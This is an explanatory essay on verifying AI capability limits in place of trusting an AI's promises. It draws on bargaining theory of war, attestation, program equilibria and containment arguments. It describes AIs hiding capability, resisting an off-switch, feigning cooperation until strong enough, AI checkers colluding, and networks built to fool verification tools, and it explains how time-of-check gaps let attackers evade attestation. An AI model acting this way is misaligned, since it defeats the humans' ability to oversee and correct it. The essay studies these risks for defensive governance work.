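# Verifying what an AI cannot do instead of trusting what it promises not to do

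## What is a certified limit, and how does it differ from a promise?

A certified limit is a verified fact that, at a stated time, a system lacks something it would need to do a forbidden act. A promise of restraint is a party's statement that it will not do a forbidden act it is able to do. The difference matters for AI safety and governance because humans may one day have to make agreements with AI systems far more capable than themselves. They may have no good way to tell whether such a system means what it says, but checking what it has available could be much easier. Most of the vocabulary comes from cryptography and arms control, where people assume the other side may be lying.

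An essay on verifying precommitments, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gives the example of a child who asks for a new video game and promises not to play it during exam week. The parent could trust the promise. Or the two of them could lock the game and the console in a time-delay safe, after the parent has checked that the door locks, the delay works and the metal isn't flimsy. The child could still break the safe open, but that would take so much effort that the parent can stop worrying.

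Both the promise and the closed safe give the parent reason to expect that the child won't play during exam week. To rely on the promise, the parent has to know enough about the child's character to predict what the child will do on Wednesday evening, bored and with the console in reach. The safe keeps the console out of reach, so it works equally well if the child is honest, dishonest, or sincere on Sunday but tempted by Wednesday.

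### The terms

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that backing out becomes impossible or costly. The commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Contracts, penalties and reputation make backing out costly but still possible. It is doubtful that any penalty could hold a much more capable AI to its word, which is the main reason to be interested in commitments that make backing out impossible or nearly so. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system could bind itself to erase the private information that someone reveals to it, which no human can reliably do. Once someone has checked that the information is gone, the AI can no longer reveal it, and its promise has become a limit.

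The prover makes a claim and the verifier checks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows these terms from computer security for a setting where the prover is a company or government and the verifier is a government body or third party. When humans deal with a capable AI, the prover is the AI itself or the people who run it, and the verifier may be much weaker than the prover. This problem is easier in one respect, because the owner of a data centre who wants to limit an AI running inside it can walk in and count the chips, whereas those verifying an international agreement have to worry about states that hide whole data centres. It is also harder, because a capable AI may think up tricks that would not occur to the humans a cheating state relies on.

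A certificate is the evidence on which a verifier accepts a claim about a limit, and the claim always has the same form:

> At time *t*, system *S* has no more than *X* of resource *R*.

A certified limit says that at time *t*, system *S* has no more than *X* of resource *R*. For example, at six o'clock on Sunday, a child has no more than zero game consoles. The time *t* has already passed when anyone reads the certificate. The system *S* needs a boundary, because a child without a console may have friends who share theirs. *X* may be zero, as when someone has unplugged every network cable, or a larger number, as in a rule that a developer may train a model only with fewer than *X* arithmetic operations. *R* has to be something the forbidden act requires, because otherwise a true certificate would not rule out the act.

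The words "no more than" make a limit hard to verify. The child can prove that she owns a console by producing it, but to confirm that she owns only one, the parent would have to look everywhere a second one could be. Baker and colleagues face the same problem on a larger scale. Their scheme needs one set of checks on whether the declared uses of computing power are what the prover claims, and another on whether anything went undeclared, on known machines or hidden ones. They don't expect these checks to provide certainty. A verifier might decide that 90 per cent confidence is enough.

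### Before the act or after it

The safe stops the game before it starts. In the essay's alternative scheme, the console stays on the shelf and an app alerts the parent whenever someone starts the game, so the parent learns of a violation only once it is under way. The alert is useful if the parent can still intervene, for example by taking the controller away, and the prospect of it may also deter the child from trying. When an act can't be undone, detecting it afterwards has little value beyond deterrence, which works only if someone can still punish the culprit.

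Researchers have proposed methods of both kinds for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of such methods, includes chips that compute only when given a valid signature, which would show that an approved filter has run on the model's inputs and outputs. The catalogue rates this as moderately feasible and one to four years off. Baker and colleagues point out that hardware locked against violations would enforce a rule as well as verify it, since the forbidden computation would never run. The catalogue also considers a rule that developers must filter dangerous knowledge out of their training data. The suggested check is to re-run part of the chips' computation to see whether the developer complied, which happens after training is over and the model exists.

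Some proposed deals with AIs rely on humans checking afterwards whether the AI kept its promise. Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) discusses bargains with AIs that have aims their makers did not want. The AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans promise to compensate it later if they can verify that it complied and that it would spend the proceeds acceptably. The proposal restricts these bargains to AIs that lack a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get their way regardless of what humans do. The bargains therefore also depend on a limit to the AI's power, though nobody has certified that limit.

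### Where the trust goes

A parent who locks a child's games console in a safe is trusting what the LessWrong essay calls the kernel and the context, instead of the child's willpower. The kernel is the checking mechanism, which here is the lock, the timer and the steel. The context is everything the parent has to assume before a closed safe can mean that the child isn't playing, including that there is no second console in the house and that no friend down the road owns the same game. The parent can inspect the kernel directly, but checking the context would mean checking the whole neighbourhood.

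The two can fail separately, and the essay takes its examples from cryptocurrency. In 2016 the kernel failed when attackers found a bug in the code of the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained around $50 million. In 2022 UST, a currency on the Terra blockchain, lost its peg to the dollar even though its code had no bug. The designers had relied on traders to keep the price at one dollar, and the traders lost faith. The crash wiped out about $45 billion of market value in under a week.

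A cap on computing power can fail in two ways. Someone might tamper with the meter, or the meter might be accurate but the cap set in the wrong place. Baker and colleagues are explicit that even after a verifier has confirmed that a developer stayed below *X* operations, somebody still has to work out separately whether staying below *X* addresses the danger that prompted the rule. The second failure looks more worrying when an AI is better than its inspectors at finding other routes, because engineers can test a meter until it breaks but can't list every way around the cap.

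### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

A weak party can check some of a much stronger party's claims, because finding an answer sometimes takes far more work than checking it. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons published the number 8,616,460,799 and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know which two numbers multiply to give it. The mathematician Derrick Norman Lehmer presented the factors, 89,681 and 96,079, in 1903. Finding them by trying one prime number after another means failing more than eight thousand times before reaching the smaller one. Checking them takes a single multiplication, which can be done with a pencil in a few minutes, and the check works even if the person who supplied them is dishonest.

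Many claims have no proof that short, but some of them can be checked by asking questions instead. In an interactive proof, an idea that *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) traces to work by Goldwasser and others in 1985, a trustworthy verifier with little computing power exchanges messages with a powerful prover that may be lying. The verifier typically picks its questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them. A sound protocol gives a false claim only a small chance of being accepted, whatever the prover tries, and a complete one lets an honest prover establish a true claim. If a false claim has an even chance of surviving each independent question, its chance of surviving ten is below one in a thousand, and its chance of surviving twenty is below one in a million. The prover does nearly all the work because it has to construct the whole proof, while the verifier, as *Trust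 but Verify* (2026) describes it, only checks single steps.

The verifier's job is small, but the verifier must do it well. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that most work on verifying the outputs of AI models either uses verification to train the models or assumes that the checker is correct. That assumption may not hold for a human checker, who has to confirm the valid answers and catch the errors before fatigue sets in. *Trust but Verify* states this condition explicitly.

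A deeper difficulty in applying this idea to limits is that they can depend on physical facts, such as the number of chips in a building, whereas a factorisation is pure arithmetic. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study computations that look up information outside the mathematics, such as human judgements or the contents of the web. Earlier researchers had proved that no protocol with a single prover can efficiently cover all such computations. If the result depends on every look-up being right, the verifier has to repeat them all, which saves no work. Chen and colleagues show that spot checks are enough when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the look-ups were wrong.

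Some limits tolerate measurement errors better than others. If inspectors add up a total over many small sites and it comes out well under the cap, a miscount at one site won't change the finding that the limit was met. A ban on network connections has no such margin, because a single cable violates it. A person or an instrument has to check both kinds of limit, and calculation alone can't establish how reliable a measurement taken at noon still is at one o'clock.

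### Five resources

So far *R* has been a games console. For an AI system, the resources to cap are mainly the five below.

| Resource | What it covers | Why a violation might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, and the arithmetic they perform over time | Training a stronger successor or running thousands of copies takes a great deal of it |
| Memory | Space for data, both on the chips and in longer-term storage | A plan that runs over weeks needs somewhere to keep its notes, and a large model can't run without room to load |
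| Network access | Connections to other machines | An attack on a distant computer needs a way out of the building |
| Physical reach | Robots, laboratory equipment, and people who will carry out instructions | Building a weapon or guarding a power supply takes hands |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | An AI that can't obtain a copy of its own weights can't set itself up somewhere else |

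Some things a violation may need are easier to check than others. Baker and colleagues base their scheme on compute because AI chips have fewer other uses than electricity and take up far more space than data or algorithms. Model weights are a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. A violation may also need skill that the system lacks, but skill doesn't come in units an inspector could count.

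Any certificate about these resources covers only time *t*, but the parent wanted to know about the whole of exam week. The value of a certified limit therefore depends on when "cannot" can replace "will not", and for how long. The safe's limit lasts long enough, because the timer keeps the door shut until the exams are over and the child won't be much stronger by Friday. A cap on compute limits less over time, because methods improve and the same number of operations achieves more each year.

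## Why might a promise from a more capable mind not be believed?

A parent may doubt a child's promise because the child could be lying, or could mean it and still give in a few days later. But a promise can be worthless even when both sides are honest and their wishes don't change. Political scientists encountered this problem while trying to explain wars.

Because war destroys things, two countries could always divide what they hold now so that both end up with more than they expect to have after fighting. Sometimes they fail to settle because each side bluffs about its strength and the other guesses wrong. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes a second reason, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Both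 would welcome a truce, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can trust the other to keep it. Talking more won't help, because each already knows what the other wants. Meeting repeatedly won't help either, because whoever is killed can't retaliate later.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that several kinds of commitment problem have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. A party that expects to be much stronger next year can offer generous terms today, but it can't credibly promise to stick to them once it no longer has to. The weaker party may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Learning more about the other side doesn't always prevent this. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain grew more willing to fight as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, because it realised he wanted more than it would ever agree to give.

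The rising party usually wants a deal. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that the models of Fearon and Powell predict a rising state will try to keep the peace so that its power can keep growing. Its eagerness to sign is therefore very weak evidence that it will honour the agreement later.

### A two-year example

Suppose humans and an AI have to divide 100 units of resources this year and another 100 next year. The numbers are illustrative. The set-up adapts one from the philosopher Simon Goldstein's paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

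If the two sides fight this year, humans would have a 90 per cent chance of winning. The winner controls the resources of both years, but the fighting destroys a fifth of them, leaving 160 of 200 units. By next year the AI will have grown so much stronger that humans would have only a 10 per cent chance of winning, and a fight then would leave 80 of that year's 100 units.

Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 160 = 144 to the humans and 0.1 × 160 = 16 to the AI. Both could do better by agreeing that humans get 75 units each year and the AI gets 25. Humans would then end up with 150 and the AI with 50.

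By next year, the AI could expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 from a fight, so it won't settle for the 25 it agreed to. It will insist on at least 72, which leaves the humans at most 28. Humans can work this out today. Even if the AI handed over all 100 of this year's units to compensate, the humans would get no more than 128 in total, and fighting now is worth 144 to them.

| Outcome | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
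| They fight this year | 144 | 16 |
| The AI keeps its promise of 75 units a year | 150 | 50 |
| The AI gives all 100 units this year and 28 next year, the most that humans could hope for | 128 | 72 |

So the humans fight. The war destroys 40 units, and the AI expects to end up with 16, though it would gladly have accepted 50. Its offer may have been sincere, but the humans can't rely on that if next year's AI will do whatever benefits it most at the time.

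Now suppose that a cap on the AI's computing power limits its chance of winning a fight next year to 30 per cent. Fighting would be worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 to the AI, slightly less than the 25 it gets from keeping its promise. Humans could expect 56 from a fight, compared with 75 from the deal. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement, so the humans can accept it without knowing anything about the AI's character.

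The cap can let the AI grow. In this example its chance of winning triples, from 10 to 30 per cent, and the deal still holds. An even looser cap could work if the AI handed over more up front. If it gave humans all of this year's units, they could still do better by accepting the deal than by fighting, as long as the AI's chance of winning next year stayed below 70 per cent. But humans have to be confident today that the cap will still be in force next year.

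### Power shifts between humans and AI

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large power shifts in favour of AI: systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities seem to appear suddenly as systems grow, and AIs may help to build better AIs, which could speed up every later improvement. The last two worry him most because they could make the shift fast. Research on wars between states suggests that a declining power with little time left has fewer chances to find allies or reach an agreement, and is more likely to attack. When power shifts gradually, the two sides may be able to adjust their bargain as they go.

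He therefore proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, and ruling out runaway self-improvement by restricting the ability of AI systems to improve other AI systems. This applies the cap from the example to the growth in capabilities that causes the power shift.

Goldstein also points out that an AI with aims of its own would probably want to improve itself, since a more capable AI can achieve more of whatever it wants. Any agreement about self-improvement therefore also affects who will be stronger in the next negotiation. Agreeing to an off-switch would likewise weaken the AI's position in every later dispute, so it has a reason to refuse. Humans may find it hard to negotiate a cap with the AI it would limit. It is easier to impose the cap early, while the AI still runs on machines they control and they don't need its consent.

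Goldstein limits his argument to AI that is roughly as powerful as humans. He thinks bargaining models are of little use for understanding a vastly stronger AI, which would lose almost nothing by fighting and so would have little reason to negotiate.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, studies a version in which humans can stop the AI's development instead of fighting a war. Humans and an AI first agree on how to share resources. Humans can then halt the transition to a more capable AI, which keeps the first agreement in place, or allow the transition and negotiate again with an AI that needs them less and has more bargaining power. They halt if they expect the second agreement to leave them worse off than the first.

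Halting can be wasteful because a more capable AI may produce so much that some division of the proceeds would make both sides better off than a halt. Mohseni proves that if the AI could bind itself in the first period to a particular share in the second, humans would halt only when no available share would be better than halting for both sides.

He also computed an example in which the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 between the two periods, and the harm to humans if negotiations fail rises from 20 to 80 per cent of their welfare before AI. He varied how independent of humans the AI becomes and how much bargaining power it gains, across 1,681 combinations. When the AI gave human welfare no weight, humans made a wasteful halt in 65 per cent of them. At a weight of 0.8, where 1 means the AI cares about nothing else, the figure rose to 86 per cent, because the friendlier AI gives humans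 such a good first agreement that they have more to lose by going on. Wasteful halts became rarer only when the AI was almost perfectly aligned, and disappeared at a weight of 0.998. These percentages count combinations in one example, so they aren't forecasts, and the weights depend on the units chosen for each side's payoff.

The result depends on several assumptions. Mohseni treats all AIs as a single party whose concern for humans stays the same in both periods. He assumes that humans can halt, and that the old agreement survives if they do. He also assumes, rather than derives from the model, that a more capable AI will need humans less, bargain harder and be able to do them more damage. Humans must know how capable the AI has become, although he shows separately that an AI expecting a halt may hide its capability. A binding commitment also has to hold an AI that may later outthink whoever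 enforces it, which is one reason he wants people to build commitment devices early.

A halt caps the AI at its present level. In the two-year example, the cap caused no loss because the resources to be shared were the same with or without it. In Mohseni's model, however, a halt means humans give up everything the more capable AI would have produced. A partial cap might save some of that, but he compares only a complete halt with an unrestricted transition.

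### Signals and foreclosure guarantees

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could prove that it means well when it is about to become much stronger. They worry that rival states might start a war to stop it from getting powerful AI, if they feared that the United States would use the AI to destroy them. The comparison with an AI making its own promises is imperfect, because here the AI is a tool and the promise comes from a state, which has elections, officials and a diplomatic record. In both cases, though, the party making the promise expects to become so strong that nobody can punish it for breaking its word.

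The first of two difficulties Patell and Guest identify is the power shift. A penalty has to deter the future United States, which may be far richer and more powerful than the present one. A fine that looks enormous today could seem trivial after AI has multiplied the economy.

The second reason is what they call a type shift. Game theorists use "type" for a player's hidden characteristics, in this case how much the country would want to dominate its rivals if it could. A country's type can change because voters replace their leaders, leaders change their minds, and the prospect of overwhelming power may make people more aggressive. In their model, a rival compares its loss from attacking now with its loss from being dominated, multiplied by the chance that a restrained country turns aggressive. If, for illustration, the rival would lose 10 by attacking and 100 by being dominated, a chance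 just over 10 per cent is enough to make it attack. An AI's type could change when its developer retrains it or replaces it with a new version.

A sender can reassure others with a costly signal, by accepting a cost that either reveals something about its intentions or changes what it would gain by breaking its promise. A simple kind is a sunk cost, which the sender pays immediately and cannot recover. For instance, a government might spend heavily on a gesture of goodwill, hoping its rivals will conclude that only a peaceful government would do so.

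Patell and Guest show why gestures of restraint fail to reassure rivals. Suppose that the United States would lose 10 in a war, and that dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would give up as much as 60, because it would avoid the war and then dominate its rivals. The aggressive government can therefore match any gesture the restrained one is willing to make, so the rivals learn nothing from the gesture about which kind of government they face.

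An AI's good behaviour is open to the same doubt as its promises. An AI that spends years being helpful may be friendly, or it may be waiting until it is strong enough to stop. An AI with hostile plans has more to gain from being trusted than a friendly one, so it has at least as strong a reason to be patient.

Some signals work better because they penalize the sender only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty were more than 50, even the aggressive government would keep its word, so the rivals wouldn't need to know which kind of government they faced. For example, a government that makes a public promise risks its reputation, and one that puts assets in escrow with a third party forfeits them if it cheats. But voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and other countries may no longer be able to. Escrow depends less on others' willingness to punish, but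 the government may value world domination more than the assets it would forfeit.

A party gives a foreclosure guarantee by doing something now that makes a harmful act very difficult or impossible later, which avoids the need to find a large enough penalty. After sending a costly signal, the United States can still attack, but it has a reason not to or has tried to show that it doesn't want to. A foreclosure guarantee takes away the ability, so it still holds if a more aggressive government comes to power, provided the new government can't undo it.

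Patell and Guest's example of a geofenced missile roughly shows how this could work. Engineers would program the missile to disable itself if it entered a rival's airspace. The rival would have to check that nobody could remove the programming and that the United States had no other missiles without it, but it would no longer have to predict what a future president might want.

Patell and Guest distinguish guarantees about an AI system's capabilities from guarantees about its propensities. A system with a capability guarantee can't design a devastating new weapon, while one with a propensity guarantee could design it but will always refuse. Either guarantee, if it worked, would stop the government from using the system to build the weapon. But when humans are worried about the AI itself, only the capability guarantee limits what it can do. The propensity guarantee is a promise of restraint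 that somebody has trained into the system, and Patell and Guest note that developers don't yet know how to make AI systems refuse reliably.

Capability guarantees are hard too. An AI that can't design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that lead to them, or help build a successor without the restriction. Rivals would also have to make sure there were no secret AI systems elsewhere. Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees speculative, and they don't expect any single measure to be enough.

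They are more optimistic when the rivals are unsure what will happen. A rival that doubts AI can give anyone such an overwhelming advantage, or expects to catch up within a few years, needs only enough reassurance, for long enough, to decide that starting a war isn't worth it. The same is true of humans dealing with an AI. In the two-year example, humans knew that the AI's chance of winning would jump to 90 per cent. If they had thought the jump unlikely, a promise without a cap might have been enough.

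### Reasons to think the AI might keep its word

People often keep promises they could break, partly because they expect to deal with each other again. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein, whose argument Mohseni summarises, propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts. An AI could then trade with humans repeatedly, to the benefit of both, and would lose all future trade if it cheated. Goldstein similarly suggests in his own paper that countries that trade with each other may be less likely to fight, because war would interrupt the trade.

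The risk of losing humans as trading partners is a good reason to expect AIs to keep their promises while they still need things from people. Mohseni objects that this reason disappears once they don't. An AI that cares nothing for humans will give them no more than their cooperation is worth to it. If humans add a tenth to what it can produce, it will give up at most a tenth. As that contribution shrinks, the AI loses less if humans stop trading with it. Salib and Goldstein accept a similar limit, setting aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

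An AI that doesn't need humans might also have no reason to hurt them. Mohseni agrees that humans would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But he expects trouble if its goals are open-ended, because it could always find a use for more land, energy and materials.

Reputation has a similar weakness. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss games in which two players meet repeatedly and can punish each other for cheating. Cooperation can do well in such games, but cheating pays in a round that both players know is the last. They compare this to the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. Great power makes it easy to break a promise but doesn't force anyone to. Some European groups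 mostly kept their agreements, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, and some rulers in history rewarded their foreign supporters generously.

An AI might also keep its word because it cares about doing so. There would then be no commitment problem, and the same is true in Mohseni's model if the AI cares enough about human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will care about keeping their word. They think humans have a sense of honour because a general dislike of cheating was easier for natural selection to produce than an instinct that switches off whenever cheating is safe. Training an AI is a different process, so they don't expect it to produce the same dislike. They allow that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but they don't expect a superintelligence to do so. They compare a weaker AI's promise to one made at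 age four, which few adults would feel bound by.

This part of their case is a forecast based on an analogy with evolution, and nobody can yet test it on a superintelligence. Developers can also aim for honesty, which natural selection couldn't do. The forecast therefore doesn't prove that no AI will ever keep a promise to humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even if an AI could make a binding commitment, humans would have no way to tell it apart from a false one. They compare the humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't tell whether a car works should pay only if more than four in five of the cars on offer do. But if the sellers are cleverer than the buyer and notice that he can't tell, they will offer him the broken ones.

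A sensible buyer who can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones will walk away from both, and an honest AI would face the same problem. It could offer humans a tool for reading its mind, but they would have to work out whether the tool was genuine, and a dishonest AI could offer one that looked just as good. The AI might not even know whether it will keep its promise, because the promise has to bind the much more capable system that it will become. Yudkowsky and Soares think that two superintelligences could solve this problem by reading each other's code, but that humans don't understand minds well enough to do the same.

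## Can a proof cover future conduct?

A proof can cover what a program will do in the future if nobody can change the program. Yudkowsky and Soares think two superintelligences could trust each other after reading each other's code, in which case each would have a proof of what the other was going to do. For most of the devices that engineers inspect today, a proof can establish only what is true now or what a machine has already computed.

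### What an attestation measures

An attestation is a signed report on the state of a device at the moment of measurement. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works for small devices such as sensors. The verifier sends the device a random number. Protected code on the device computes a short string from this number, a secret key and the whole contents of the program memory. The verifier has the same key and a copy of the expected program, so it can do the same calculation and compare the results. If even one instruction in the program has changed, the strings won't match. The device can't reuse an old answer, because the random number is new each time.

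A match shows which program was in memory during the measurement, but a different program may have been there a minute before or may be there a minute after. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

In *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*, Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues showed how to exploit the gap between measuring a program and running it on an ordinary PC. Many PCs contain a chip that stores measurements of software and signs reports about them. The computer takes those measurements when it loads a program. The researchers loaded a login program, let the computer measure it, then changed one instruction in the running copy so that it accepted wrong passwords. The chip's record still matched the original program. When they removed their tool, the program returned to its original state, so a later measurement would have found nothing wrong.

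De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues worry about the sensors that measure a city's electricity use. An attacker could install software that reports false readings, then restore the proper software just before the daily check. The attacker doesn't need to know the schedule, because the malware can erase itself when the verifier's request arrives.

Checking more often leaves the device less time for other work. On the processors studied, measuring four kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second. If the fastest malware needed a million cycles to get in, do its work and leave, the device could be sure of catching it only by starting each measurement less than a million cycles after the last one ended. It would then spend almost four-fifths of its time measuring itself. Malware that only had to flip a switch could be much faster.

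The team's solution, RATA, is a small extra circuit that detects any change to the program memory and records the time of the latest one. Software can't alter the record, and the attestation covers it, so the verifier learns both which program is in memory and how long it has been there. Malware can't avoid detection by erasing itself, because erasing is also a change. A second version of RATA works without a clock and shows only whether anything has changed since the verifier's last successful check. Either version adds less than 5 per cent to the processor's circuitry.

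Suppose a verifier checks a device at noon on Friday and finds that its program last changed on Monday morning. The verifier then knows that the program stayed the same from Monday morning until the check, but not whether it will change a minute later. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues say that attestation "does not prevent future binary modifications". They also exclude attackers who tamper with the hardware, and RATA's record doesn't cover changes to data. That omission would matter for an AI because computers usually store a neural network's weights as data, so someone could replace the weights without changing the program that runs them.

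Measurement can detect corruption but can't prevent it. In *Principles of Layered Attestation*, Rowe (2016) studies systems in which lower layers measure the ones above. He proves that when measurement runs from the bottom up, an attacker can go unnoticed only by corrupting something in the short time since its measurement or by corrupting a deeper layer, which is usually better protected. Both are hard for a human attacker, but a capable AI might find the first easier because software can do a lot in one second.

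A manufacturer could stop a program from being changed after it is checked by storing it in read-only memory. As De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out, this would keep malware out but would also prevent updates, so any bug would be permanent. However, a verifier who reads the program today would know which program will run tomorrow, and might then be able to prove what it will do.

### Programs that read each other

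Game theorists have studied such proofs using a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 2, the other gets 2 | You get 0, the other gets 3 |
| **You defect** | You get 3, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

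Whatever the other player does, you get one more by defecting. The same is true for the other player, so you both defect and get 1 each, when you would have got 2 each by cooperating. As with Fearon's gunslingers, promising to cooperate doesn't help.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 2 each. If one player switches to a program with different code, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the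 two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they will never meet again and may not care about each other.

CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the code does. Looking at how the other program behaves would be better. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say one in ten, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on. But every simulation has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain, and all the programs further up copy that move.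 Against this program, one that always defects would get 3 a tenth of the time and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.2, which is less than the 2 it could have got by cooperating.

Another program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), searches all proofs up to some maximum length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it doesn't find one. No opponent can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

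Duclaux and colleagues report a result by Critch and others that DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself, provided the maximum proof length is large enough. This outcome is harder to foresee because each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which seems to depend on the other finding a proof first.

The explanation uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If there is a short enough proof of P, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone can prove this from the code. By Löb's theorem, whenever a system can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, the system can also prove the statement itself. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the proof of P is short enough for DupocBot to find.

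DupocBot therefore has a proof of what its opponent will do before the opponent acts, so proofs can cover future conduct. Duclaux and colleagues warn that AIs assigned to check each other might collude in the same way. In their experiments, programs could sustain more cooperation when they knew more about each other.

### What the proof takes for granted

The rules of the game guarantee several things that are hard to guarantee elsewhere. The program a player submits is the one that plays. If players could swap programs after the inspection, there would again be a gap between check and use, and reading the code would prove nothing. The computer also runs each program exactly as written, and a program's only input is its opponent's code. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a program that never finishes can count as defecting.

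Outside the game, a proof about an AI's conduct would have to look like this:

> If program *P* is the one that runs, the hardware runs it correctly, and its inputs stay within the set *D*, then *P* will never do *F*.

Mathematics can prove that an AI will not do something if certain conditions hold, without proving that they will hold. These are persistence conditions, and someone has to keep them true, for example by locking the memory and guarding the building. A proof of future conduct therefore combines a proof about an object that exists now with assumptions about what will stay the same.

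The condition that *P* is the program that runs is hard to meet for an AI that can rewrite itself or start other programs, because the proof would have to cover those programs too. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* uses Löb's theorem to argue that a self-improving AI can't, in general, prove that a more powerful successor will be reliable, and concludes that safety claims about such systems can only be probabilistic. The theorem does make it hard for a system to show that everything an equally strong or stronger system might prove is true. But it doesn't rule out proofs of specific facts about a particular successor, such as that it never writes to a certain part of memory.

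A proof about a network can also fail to hold on the hardware that runs it. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on how precisely the machine stores them and the order in which it adds them. If a computer adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216, the answer is 1 in a format called double precision but 0 in single precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that tools for verifying neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but the networks people use have rounding errors. They built networks that detect the conditions they are running under and misbehave only on some machines, and these networks fooled every verification tool they tested. A proof would have to cover the network as it runs on a particular machine, which they argue is much harder to compute.

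### Is the question decidable?

Even if all the conditions hold, someone still has to find the proof. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no one can find such a proof for a superintelligence. The argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

No checker can always tell whether running a program would harm humans. If one existed, we could take any program that is harmless by itself and write a new one that runs it and then, if it ever stops, harms humans. The new program would harm humans only if the old one stopped, so the checker could always tell whether a program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

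*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that a verifier needs a proof about one program, not a method that works for every program. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

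Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, with inputs as complex as the state of the world. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such a restricted system could help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, but their theorem doesn't prove that it couldn't.

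A verifier can also avoid the theorem by using a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and refusing to run any program the checker can't clear. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice any method will have at least a small error rate. But a cautious checker can reject some harmless programs and never accept a harmful one, though it might then reject every AI that anyone would want to use.

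Turing's proof also assumes that the computer has unlimited memory. A computer with ten bits of memory can be in only 1,024 states. If it runs for 1,024 steps without outside input, it must have been in some state twice, and it will repeat that loop forever. The checker can therefore run the program for 1,024 steps and see whether it stops. If the program takes inputs, the checker has to try every possible input in every state, but the number of cases is still finite. A certified cap on memory therefore makes the question decidable in principle.

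Finite memory usually doesn't make the question answerable in practice, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible states. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues designed RATA for small processors that can address about 64 kilobytes, or 524,288 bits. The number of possible states for that much memory has more than 157,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. A server that runs a large AI model has millions of times more memory than one of these processors.

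Capping the length of the program instead wouldn't help much. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a program, with only six internal states and an unlimited tape to write on, that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before stopping.

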